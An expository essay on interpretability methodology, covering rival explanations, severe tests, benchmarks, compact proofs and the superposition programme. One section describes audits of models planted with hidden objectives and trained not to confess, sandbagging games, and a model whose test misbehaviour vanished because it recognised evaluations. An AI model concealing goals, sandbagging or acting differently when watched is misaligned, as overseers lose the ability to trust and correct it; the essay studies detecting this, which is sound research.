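*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds one algorithm in both networks at a more abstract level. It is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining partial information about it. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8. Similarly, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and together the groups single out one answer.

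For the two networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues re-examined, the evidence now favours a single account of how the first layer combines the numbers. Accuracy could not have decided between the clock and pizza algorithms, because both give the right answers. The dispute moved forward through an observation for which the two algorithms imply different results.

### Matrices and cosets

It is less clear whether networks that combine permutations do so by multiplying matrices or by using cosets, which are blocks of permutations. The objections to the coset account show that it is incomplete, but not that the matrix account is right.

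Modular addition suggests that the two accounts may be more compatible than they look. Placing a number on a circle represents it as a rotation, which is a simple kind of matrix, and the evenly spaced answers that a group of neurons favours are approximate cosets. Both accounts can therefore be true of the same network, with one describing how it encodes the numbers and the other describing what its neurons respond to. For permutations, the accounts still conflict if one includes matrix multiplication and the other rules it out. To test whether the network multiplies matrices, someone would need an intervention that disrupts the matrix product but leaves the blocks intact, or the reverse.

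### Adding questions to remove rivals

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a general way to see why rivals survive. It describes every interpretability task by three choices. The first is a set of queries, meaning questions about what the network does normally or under intervention, with a weight for each. The others are a class of admissible explanations and a measure of error. An explanation *e* then has a total error of

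*L*(*e*) = weighted average, over all queries, of the error in *e*'s answer.

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest total error *L*, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. IIA equals 1 − *L* if the queries are swaps with equal weights and a wrong output counts as an error of 1.

The paper gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. The possible circuits contain A, B, both or neither, and any part outside the circuit is fixed at 0.

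| | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | X = 0, but A set to 1 | X = 0, but B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who looks only at normal outputs can reject the empty circuit, but the other three circuits fit those outputs perfectly. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A, and setting A to 1 rules out the circuit with only B, which leaves the circuit with both parts.

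Adding queries can remove rivals in this way, but dropping queries never can, because an explanation that answers a long list of queries correctly also answers any shorter list taken from it. This assumes that some admissible explanation answers every query exactly. If all of them are approximate, changing the queries can change which one fits best.

A researcher can also remove rivals by narrowing the class of explanations, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that readers should treat such a restriction as an assumption rather than a finding. The right remedy depends on the source of the ambiguity. Probes and SAEs usually leave several explanations open because the data are too limited to distinguish them, so restricting the class of explanations helps. With circuits, the ambiguity often arises because the network has several pathways that are each sufficient, and intervening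 on more parts of the network can help. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the pathways.

### Simplicity, truth and usefulness

When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this approach for interpretability and propose comparing explanations by a set of virtues that includes simplicity. Such preferences can be sensible. In the XOR network, for example, simplicity counts against the algorithm that needlessly checks "A or B" twice.

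But simplicity cannot determine whether "A or B" is in the first neuron or the third. It does worse in the two-part network, where the circuits with only A and only B are equally simple. Exchanging A and B leaves that network unchanged, so no preference that treats the two parts alike can choose between these circuits. Simplicity also favors either of them over the circuit with both parts, which is the only one that survives the interventions. It therefore seems safer to use explanatory virtues such as simplicity after experiments have removed as many rivals as they can.

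Realists, who believe that a network has one true explanation, can accept these results. The two-part network has a true explanation and the extra queries find it, so a realist can blame the XOR counts on weak criteria. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion, under which an explanation must account for all the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. Realists need identifiability most, because evidence that fits several algorithms cannot show which one is true.

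Still, there may be no criterion that always leaves exactly one explanation. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian terms. The two formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions, so physicists cannot choose between them by experiment.

A pragmatist would say that if two explanations predict and control a network equally well, either will do. Méloux and colleagues read part of Wu and colleagues' reply to Makelov and colleagues as pragmatist, because it defends explanations that remain useful for prediction and manipulation even if they rely on a dormant path.

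This is reasonable as long as the explanations make the same predictions about everything the user will go on to do. Suppose the output of the two-part network is harmful, and an engineer who believes that A alone produces it removes A to stop it. B will keep producing the output, so the explanation fails the first time the engineer uses it, even though it predicted every normal output correctly. Pragmatists can ignore rival explanations that differ only on questions they will never ask, but they have to look for the others as carefully as realists do.

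One could start by excluding head A and running the same search on the rest of the model. If a second head, C, passes the same tests, a researcher needs an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. In the France prompt, the researcher could patch head A from the Italy prompt and head C from the Spain prompt. An answer of "Rome" would favour head A, and "Madrid" would favour head C. If the favoured head varies from one pair of countries to another, it would be accurate to report that either head can supply the country.

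## Checking the explanation against new cases and known answers

Suppose the experiments favour head A over head C for every pair of countries on the researcher's list. The explanation may still be overfitted, because the researcher chose the heads, the prompts and the wording of the claim while looking at the same fifty countries. To find out, the researcher has to predict something that wasn't used to build the explanation.

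### Why a successful prediction counts for more

Philosophers distinguish predicting a result from accommodating it, which means building a theory to fit a result that is already known. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell held that a theory cannot correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. Logic seems to support Mill, since a theory fits a result equally well whichever came first.

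The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes an example by Patrick Maher that supports Whewell's view. One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the results and adds that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another writes down 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. The two lists are identical, but most people would trust the second person far more about the hundredth toss. The first person needed no method to record tosses they had already seen, but the second is very unlikely to have guessed 99 tosses correctly by luck, so they probably have a reliable method.

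Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, argues that tests should be judged by their severity, and that timing is only a rough guide to it. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. Sometimes even the data used to form a hypothesis can test it severely. For example, a teacher calculates a class's average exam score from the scores themselves, but a wrong average would not fit them. In other cases, reusing the data invalidates the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many pairs, some would correlate strongly by chance, just as a few of the dead salmon's voxels passed the threshold. A researcher who searches hundreds of attention heads for one that seems to track countries runs the same risk.

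A prediction can also be new without being a severe test. Someone who thinks head A carries the country might predict that the model will complete "France's capital city is" with "Paris". It probably will, but it would do so whichever head carried the country. Predicting a mistake is usually a more severe test. If head A attends to the wrong country in some long sentences that name two, the explanation implies that the model will give the wrong capital in those sentences, which few other explanations would imply.

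### Behaviour on a new kind of input

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could predict a network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs from its internal activity on familiar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. In training, valid strings such as "(())" were properly nested, and invalid ones such as "()))" had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting. The two rules disagree about strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of each parenthesis but in the wrong order. They left such strings out of training and used them as the test.

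Eighteen of the one-layer networks followed neither rule on the new strings. They only checked whether the string began with an opening parenthesis. They cannot have relied on this for the familiar strings, because it would have misclassified half of the invalid ones. New inputs are therefore worth trying, because an explanation of these networks could have been right about every familiar string and still failed on the new ones.

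Li and colleagues predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule if it had a particular kind of attention head. At some positions in a badly nested string, the closing parentheses so far outnumber the opening ones. The head had to separate these positions from the others, by giving them either more or less attention, on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

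Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head classified most of the new strings by the nesting rule. Of all the networks that did so, 68% had such a head. Some training settings produced the nesting rule nearly every time, which makes the 96% less impressive. Li and colleagues therefore compared the heads with two other ways of predicting whether a network follows the rule. One used only the training settings, such as the number of layers, and the other used simple statistics of the network's attention that don't involve nesting, such as its largest value. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule above a randomly chosen one that does not, so guessing gives 0.5.

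| Basis for the prediction | New networks, familiar settings | New networks, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Predictions based on the heads were better than those based on the training settings only when the settings were unfamiliar, and they were never better than those based on uninterpreted attention statistics. The network's internals contain useful information about its future behaviour, but interpreting them did not improve the predictions in this experiment.

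Li and colleagues ablated the heads' attention by spreading it evenly over the string. Some heads always favoured the positions that broke the nesting rule, and ablating these made networks follow the rule less often. Other heads favoured different positions depending on how the string ended. Ablating these made networks follow the rule *more* often, even though they predicted the rule about as well as the first type.

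Li and colleagues conclude that an interpretation can be valuable for its predictions even if it does not describe the mechanism. That is reasonable if the aim is to forecast failures. But the prediction was not a severe test of a mechanistic explanation. The claim that these heads carry out the nesting rule would have predicted the networks' behaviour correctly, even though it is false for one type of head. An ablation on familiar strings would not have exposed the error either, because it lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average. The researchers had to intervene on the new inputs to find it.

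In a second experiment, 79 language models turned statements into questions. A similar type of head again predicted which grammatical rule a model would follow, but ablating it had almost no effect.

Researchers can also use new inputs to choose between rival explanations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* discusses a translation system that may use a person's profession as a proxy for gender or may use gender directly. Both findings can be reproduced, so researchers need inputs for which the two explanations predict different translations to tell which one to act on.

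### Rebuilding the mechanism by hand

Another prediction is that a network built according to the explanation will behave like the original. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) details the hand-built curve detectors that Olah and colleagues had used as evidence. In its account of the image classifier InceptionV1, early neurons respond to edges at particular angles. Later layers combine these responses into short lines, then into longer lines and rough curves, and finally into clean curves. Each layer contains rotated copies of much the same neuron, so one pattern of weights explains a whole family. Without this symmetry, researchers would have about fifty times as much to explain.

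Researchers wrote a small program that used their explanation of how a network detects curves to set roughly 50,000 weights over five layers, without copying the original weights. They then showed both networks artificial curves and compared the responses. The hand-built neurons' responses approximated those of the original neurons across a range of curve sizes and angles.

This was a severe test of whether the described steps are enough to detect curves, but not of whether InceptionV1 uses only those steps. The hand-built detectors were less robust to colours and textures than the originals, so the account was missing whatever makes the originals robust. It was also missing some detectors. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used SAEs to find additional ones that filled gaps in the known set and were not apparent from single neurons. An accurate copy of ten neurons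 can therefore miss other directions that the network uses to detect curves.

A more demanding test would put the hand-built part into the original network and check whether the later layers still work, because they might depend on something that comparing responses to simple curves does not measure.

### Proving a bound from the explanation

Predictions about new inputs usually cover only a sample of them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead used an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. In their explanation, the head pays more attention to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one) and copies the number it attends to.

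There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can run the network on all of them and find its exact accuracy. This is a valid proof, but it is long and requires no understanding of how the network works. A compact proof uses the explanation to avoid checking most of the inputs separately. For example, the network's structure guarantees that if the network is right on certain simple inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the more varied inputs made from them.

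Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst case. Suppose the explained parts of a network put the right answer 10 points ahead of its nearest competitor, and two unexplained parts can each shift that gap by up to 3 points. The right answer would still win by at least 4 points. If each part could shift the gap by up to 6 points, the proof would have to count the input as a possible error, even if the two parts never shift it in the same direction.

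| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, on average | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Separates the network into its main paths | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Uses the whole explanation of how the paths work | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also reduces the head's attention to a simple preference for larger numbers | 67.5% | 4 million |
| Makes the same reduction but estimates its error more crudely | 28.4% | 4 million |

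With a poor explanation, the proof has to assume the worst case more often, so the guarantee is lower. To raise the guarantee, the researcher has to check more cases, which makes the proof longer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore see compact proofs as a way to grade any causal-mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity together. Gross and colleagues found some evidence that this works. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose attention was more accurately described as simply favoring larger numbers.

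A lucky choice of test inputs cannot inflate the guarantee, and the guarantee holds even if the explanation behind it is wrong. But a low guarantee does not show that the explanation is bad. The proofs in the last two rows of the table use the same simplification of the head's attention, but their guarantees differ by 39 percentage points because they handle the error differently. Gross and colleagues also tried separately simplifying each of the three matrices that determine the attention. Each simplification introduced only a small error, but the worst possible combination of the three errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They expect this problem to be serious in larger networks, where errors can build up over many layers.

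### A neuroscientist's view of a microprocessor

The tests so far evaluate a single explanation. Researchers can also test the methods that produce explanations by applying them to a system whose mechanism is already known and checking whether they find it. This complements the use of a null model, which shows whether a method reports a mechanism that does not exist.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience on a system whose workings were already known. They chose the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. Engineers had already photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly, record every transistor and disable any of them. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders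 and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and analysed the recordings as neuroscientists would analyse a brain.

| Analysis | What it returned | What the chip is really like |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is only one physical type. |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and some stopped only one | No transistor is specific to a game. Each helps with a simple operation such as addition. |
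| Comparing a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with a strong preference for certain brightness levels | The five they show have no direct role in setting the brightness. |
| Averaging the activity of each region | Rhythms like those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation. |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some real influences, and a link between two parts of the decoder | The link is spurious, and in Pitfall the analysis missed a real influence. |
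| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information. |

An engineering student would say that the chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on other parts of the chip. Those parts might add two stored numbers and save the result. The part that adds is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. None of the analyses produced this description, although Jonas and Kording had complete data and could repeat any experiment.

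The disabling experiment is especially relevant to interpretability because it is an ablation. Its results were correct, but a researcher could easily have mistakenly reported a "Donkey Kong transistor". Testing the explanation on another game would probably expose the mistake because, as Jonas and Kording point out, a transistor's importance to these games is unlikely to carry over to others.

Their study leaves room for useful experiments on the chip. They recorded only the start-up of each game, which involves many operations at once, and they suggest that disabling transistors would be more informative if the chip repeated a single operation. They also say the right structure would be reasonably easy to test once someone had proposed it. The mistake was expecting standard analyses to produce an explanation by themselves. Interpretability researchers can often choose a narrower task, as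 they did with the indirect-object circuit, but they still have to propose the mechanism.

### Networks with a known program inside

A neural network with a known mechanism is a closer match to the systems that interpretability researchers study. *Tracr* (2023) introduces a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can then run a circuit-finding method on the transformer and compare the result with the program. They can also test how well they understand part of a trained network by replacing it with a compiled part. The explanation of the curve detectors still needed this more demanding test.

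However, compiled weights may be much tidier than trained ones. The two artificial circuits that passed all of Shi and colleagues' tests came from compiled programs, while most of the circuits from trained networks failed. A method could therefore do well on compiled networks because they lack the backup heads and overlapping features that cause trouble in trained ones. *Tracr* also acknowledges that researchers will probably never compile a full language model this way.

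*InterpBench* (2024) tries to make the test networks more realistic. It provides 86 small transformers that learned a chosen circuit through training. The training rewards a network when swapping its internal values has the effect a given program predicts. An earlier version of this training did not reliably produce the right circuit, so *InterpBench* uses a stricter one.

The benchmark could separate some circuit-finding methods but not others. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, was substantially better at finding the true circuits than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep. But ACDC did not differ significantly from a method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients. According to *InterpBench*, a method that fails on these networks will not give faithful results on the largest language models. That is plausible, but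 success on these networks is much weaker evidence about how a method will do on a language model, because each network is very small and has only one circuit, whereas a language model runs many overlapping ones.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) tests methods on ordinary language models instead. The benchmark covers four tasks and five models. One part compares methods for finding the circuit for a task, and the other compares methods for finding where a model stores a variable of a proposed algorithm. Methods that estimate each component's importance, or that learn which components to keep, did best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search did best at finding variables. It looks for a rotation of the activations in which swapping the variable's value between inputs changes the output as the algorithm predicts. SAE latents did no better than individual neurons at this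 task.

The comparison with SAEs is a fair test of which tool to use for this job, but distributed alignment search has an advantage because it learns from examples of the variable, while an SAE trains without labels.

The drawback of this greater realism is that nobody knows the complete mechanism of an ordinary language model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports a competition based on MIB, describes scoring that doesn't require one. For circuits, each method produces several of different sizes, and its score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. For variables, the score depends on whether an intervention changes the model's behaviour as the algorithm predicts. Researchers use the same kinds of measure when they have no known answer, so the benchmark can rank methods without showing that the best one is right.

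In the competition's circuit track, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both improved scores, which is encouraging. In the other track, non-linear methods improved scores substantially. They may have found variables that linear methods miss, but the higher scores might also reflect the methods' flexibility, since Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted non-linear map can match almost any algorithm to a network. Testing the methods on networks with a known program would help to show which explanation is right.

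### Auditing models with planted behaviours

Researchers can also plant a behaviour in a full-sized language model and test whether an auditor who does not know what it is can find it. The researchers then know what the model does but not the mechanism that produces it. In one such test in 2025, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective.

Human teams are scarce, and they cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They trained some copies on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train the copies not to confess, which produced 56 models. The agent, which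 ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about its behaviour after each investigation. An investigation was successful if any guess was right.

With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% and did not use the model's internals. In this tool, a second language model wrote the openings of many texts, the audited model continued them, and the agent read the results.

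The tools that used the model's internals helped only in some cases. On models trained with documents and the weaker method of preventing confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with example conversations and the same method, they made hardly any difference. With the stronger method, they lowered the success rate by more than three percentage points for both kinds of model. Steering the model towards honesty was particularly harmful because it often made models falsely admit to misbehaviour, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

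How useful an SAE appears depends on what it is compared with. Among the models trained with documents and the weaker method, the agent found the opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With an SAE it succeeded in 8, after seeing latents related to regulation and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 15 runs without any access to the internals when it could force the model to begin its answers with chosen words and a second model helped to choose them.

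*Pando* (2026) makes this comparison stricter by giving every method the same budget and the same record of questions and answers. It also varies whether the model explains its decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as every tool that used its internals. Access to the internals helped only when a tool isolated the features relevant to the decision. *Pando* suggests that interpretability is most useful when a model's own explanation is missing or false.

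Sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test, is one such case. Sheshadri and colleagues report that auditors in an earlier game could not identify sandbagging models from their answers alone. But the game is not good evidence for interpretability tools. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) explains that researchers explored several promising techniques, including SAEs and some probes, only after the game had ended and they knew which models were sandbagging. This is accommodation, and a signal is easier to find when one knows where it should be. The game also had ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often a technique would succeed.

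Other studies have found that a tool's usefulness depends on what it is used to find. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent looked for biases that researchers had planted in medical language models. All three interpretability tools helped it find racial biases, but steering lowered its success rate on age biases by 21 percentage points. The agent made only three attempts per model, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

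An auditor may also be persuaded by evidence just because it comes from inside the model. To check for this, *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) pairs some cases with a placebo, which is internal evidence from a different case in the same format. An auditor who cites the placebo as readily as evidence from the correct case is not checking whether the evidence is relevant.

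A comparison group should also include models with nothing planted in them. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour and the agent has this information, so its success rate does not measure how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a design that can measure false alarms. GPT-6 Astra audits medical prediction models by querying them, without being told which ones contain a planted flaw. It also audits two unflawed networks with access to their weights, which can show whether that access leads it to report flaws that do not exist.

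Even a well-controlled audit tests tools on behaviours that researchers planted with brief extra training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that the results can depend heavily on how this training was done, and that nobody knows whether they carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues have the same concern, because such training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations. A tool that finds a planted behaviour may be detecting those changes, which might not occur when a behaviour develops gradually.

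## When a test fails: revising the explanation or rescuing it

Suppose the explanation of head A held for all fifty countries on the list, but when the researcher patches in the head's activations from a prompt about Australia, the model answers "Paris" instead of "Canberra". The researcher could propose that a second head also carries the names of some countries, or could limit the claim to the original fifty. Both changes fit the result, but only the first leads to a new prediction, that patching both heads at once will produce "Canberra".

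### Lakatos on good and bad revisions

The philosopher Imre Lakatos, writing around 1970, used this difference to judge whole research programmes, rather than single hypotheses, by how their members respond to failure. A programme has a hard core of ideas that its members keep and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. A revision is progressive if it predicts something new and at least some of the new predictions come true. If the revisions only absorb known failures, the programme is degenerating.

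In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, proposed an unseen planet and calculated its position, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found Vulcan, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the irregularity. Proposing Vulcan was still reasonable, because astronomers could look for it. Defending the proposal would have become unreasonable if they had responded to each failed search by supposing that the planet was a little smaller and dimmer.

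Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme, because it can recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a deadline, the standard never requires anyone to give up a programme. That seems right, but researchers can still use the standard to track whether a programme is progressing or degenerating.

### Signs that an explanation has stopped being testable

One sign of rescue is that the scope of a claim shrinks after each failure. A researcher might first claim that head A handles all countries, then only European countries, then only European countries in short prompts. A single restriction can be a discovery if the researcher can explain where the boundary lies. For example, if head A handles only countries with one-token names, the researcher can predict which untested countries it will fail on.

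Researchers may also blame every exception on the tool. Sometimes the tool is at fault, as when a linear probe failed on Othello-GPT because of the probe's labels, and new labels led to a prediction that came true. But a researcher who distrusts a patch when the model still answers "Paris" should also distrust the same kind of patch when the model answers "Rome".

A third sign is a change of metric after the result. Suppose a researcher predicted that the patch would produce the right capital for 90% of pairs, but it does so for only 70%. The researcher instead reports that the right capital became more likely in 96% of pairs. The new metric may be better, but the researcher has to test it on new countries.

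The last sign is that nobody can name a result that would make them abandon the explanation. Some interpretability researchers have named one in a post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They accept that features might take up several dimensions, since most work could adapt to that, but they write that "it's back to the drawing board" if representations are not mathematically linear.

### The superposition hypothesis

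That commitment belongs to the programme that has dominated the field since about 2022. Its core claim is that a network represents sparse features as directions, and that it represents more features than it has dimensions. The programme began with neurons like the one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs.

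The main evidence that superposition is possible comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Elhage and colleagues published in 2022. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of features, *x*, into fewer numbers, *h*, and then rebuild the list:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

The smallest case has two features and one number to store them in. If *W* is (1, −1) and *b* is zero, then *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the network outputs ReLU(*h*) for the first feature and ReLU(−*h*) for the second. The network recovers both values exactly when only one feature is active, but if both equal 1, they cancel and it outputs zero for both.

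Suppose each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the other. Sharing the number between the two features gives an average squared error of 2*p*², because the network makes two errors whenever both are active. Using the number for the first feature alone gives an error of *p*, because the network misses the second feature whenever it is active. Sharing is better whenever *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it.

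The trained networks behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. A network with two dimensions for five features stored only the two most important features when all five were usually active. As the features became rarer, it stored four of them in two opposite pairs, and then all five as the corners of a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues built sparse features and a shortage of space into their experiment, so it shows what training does under those conditions, not that language models meet them. But the hypothesis predicted that an SAE would find clearer units than neurons in a real model. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers decomposed 512 neurons of a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 latents, which were much easier to interpret than the neurons. Because this prediction succeeded, the programme was at that point progressive in Lakatos's sense.

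### Splitting and absorption

Anthropic's researchers found that a latent in a small sparse autoencoder (SAE) often becomes several in a larger one, which they called feature splitting. They suggested that features come in families with similar directions, which a larger SAE separates more finely. This predicts that the new latents will point in similar directions, and they often do. Leask and colleagues weakened the hope that a large enough SAE would find the true features when they found that latents in large SAEs also combine simpler concepts. The usual advice now is to choose a size that suits the task. This is sensible, but as a revision it only accommodates the failure, because it no longer predicts what any particular SAE should contain.

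In 2024, Chanin and colleagues described feature absorption, in which a latent for words beginning with S could stay inactive on some of those words, such as "short", because a latent for the particular word also represented its first letter. Anyone who tested the first latent on a few examples would have given it a label that failed on some words, without being able to predict which ones.

According to this explanation, the fault lies in the tool, but others could check that claim. The word "short" always begins with S, so the sparsity penalty is lower if one latent covers both facts, as with the "blue square" latent. The explanation therefore predicts absorption wherever one feature implies another, and Chanin and colleagues found it in artificial data built that way. It also predicts that a different training objective will reduce absorption, and Matryoshka SAEs, which use nested dictionaries,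 did reduce it. This is the most progressive of the revisions to the SAE programme, although Matryoshka SAEs still missed most of the known features in one of Korznikov and colleagues' experiments.

### The error that remains

An SAE never rebuilds activations exactly. To measure the effect of this error, researchers can replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that a model with one of the best SAEs of the time inserted in a single layer usually did no better than one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute.

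Papers had reported the change in loss on a linear scale, which made the damage look small. Bushnaq points out that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. An SAE might capture only half of a model's features, or a tenth, and still raise the loss by only a small fraction. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, largely agreed and called the usual score misleadingly high. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that converting loss into compute is hard to get right and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

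One possible defence is that the part the SAE misses is just interference between overlapping features. If so, this error should contain no concepts of its own. But Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that when researchers make SAEs larger, the new latents capture concepts that had been in the error. They also see no sign that the error is going away.

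Another defence is that a description has to accept some error to be readable. *Methodological disaster zone* explains that without the pressure towards sparsity, an SAE could learn to copy the activations almost perfectly, which would explain nothing. That is true, but the defence can excuse any amount of error unless someone says how much would be too much. After working on SAEs for much of a year, the DeepMind team still could not say how low the error needed to be.

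### Weak results on practical tasks

The DeepMind team learned more from tasks with a clear right answer. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable latents would be more robust than an ordinary probe and so do better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but it mostly did not. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget chosen knowledge. In March 2025 the team announced it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

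A later case had a similar result. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's tests had fallen to 0%, because the model was good at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one. Nanda and colleagues say that a year earlier they would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier.

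Some supporters of SAEs answer that the classifiers were an unfair test because nobody used the latents' labels. They argue that a fairer test would let a person read the labels and exclude misleading latents. They raised this objection after the bad result, but it implies a new prediction, that classifiers edited this way will do better on unfamiliar text.

The DeepMind team revised its claim to say that SAEs are good for discovering something unexpected, while a researcher who already knows what to look for should build a dataset for it. This claim is narrower than the original, but others can still test where it holds. In AuditBench, an SAE helped an agent find a model's hidden opposition to AI regulation, though the agent had not been told what to look for. This only weakly supports the revised claim, because a method that did not use the model's internals found the opposition more often.

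### The return of the neuron

All these revisions left the core of the programme unchanged. In 2026, several groups questioned whether researchers had needed to abandon neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do, which removed one of the main reasons for training an SAE.

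Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* goes much further. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, whose examples persuaded much of the field that networks pack unrelated things together, and now calls that interpretation of the examples a mistake. In one, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network reads that combination.

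Cammarata calls the rival explanation recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's new responses grow out of its existing ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". If features share neurons through superposition, neurons in a smaller network should respond to more unrelated things, whereas under recursive generalisation they should just be coarser. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and found coarser neurons in the smaller networks, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car.

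The architectural improvements also made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none, without changing the model's size or training data. This is strong evidence that a shortage of neurons had not made that layer hard to interpret.

In language models, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

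That second choice could make the new account hard to refute. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, but almost any two topics can be connected in enough steps. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators usually found a pattern even in sentences selected using random directions. A record of training allows a better test, because an offshoot should appear after the response it supposedly grew from. Cammarata reports seeing this everywhere, but a count compared with a null of randomly paired responses would be more convincing.

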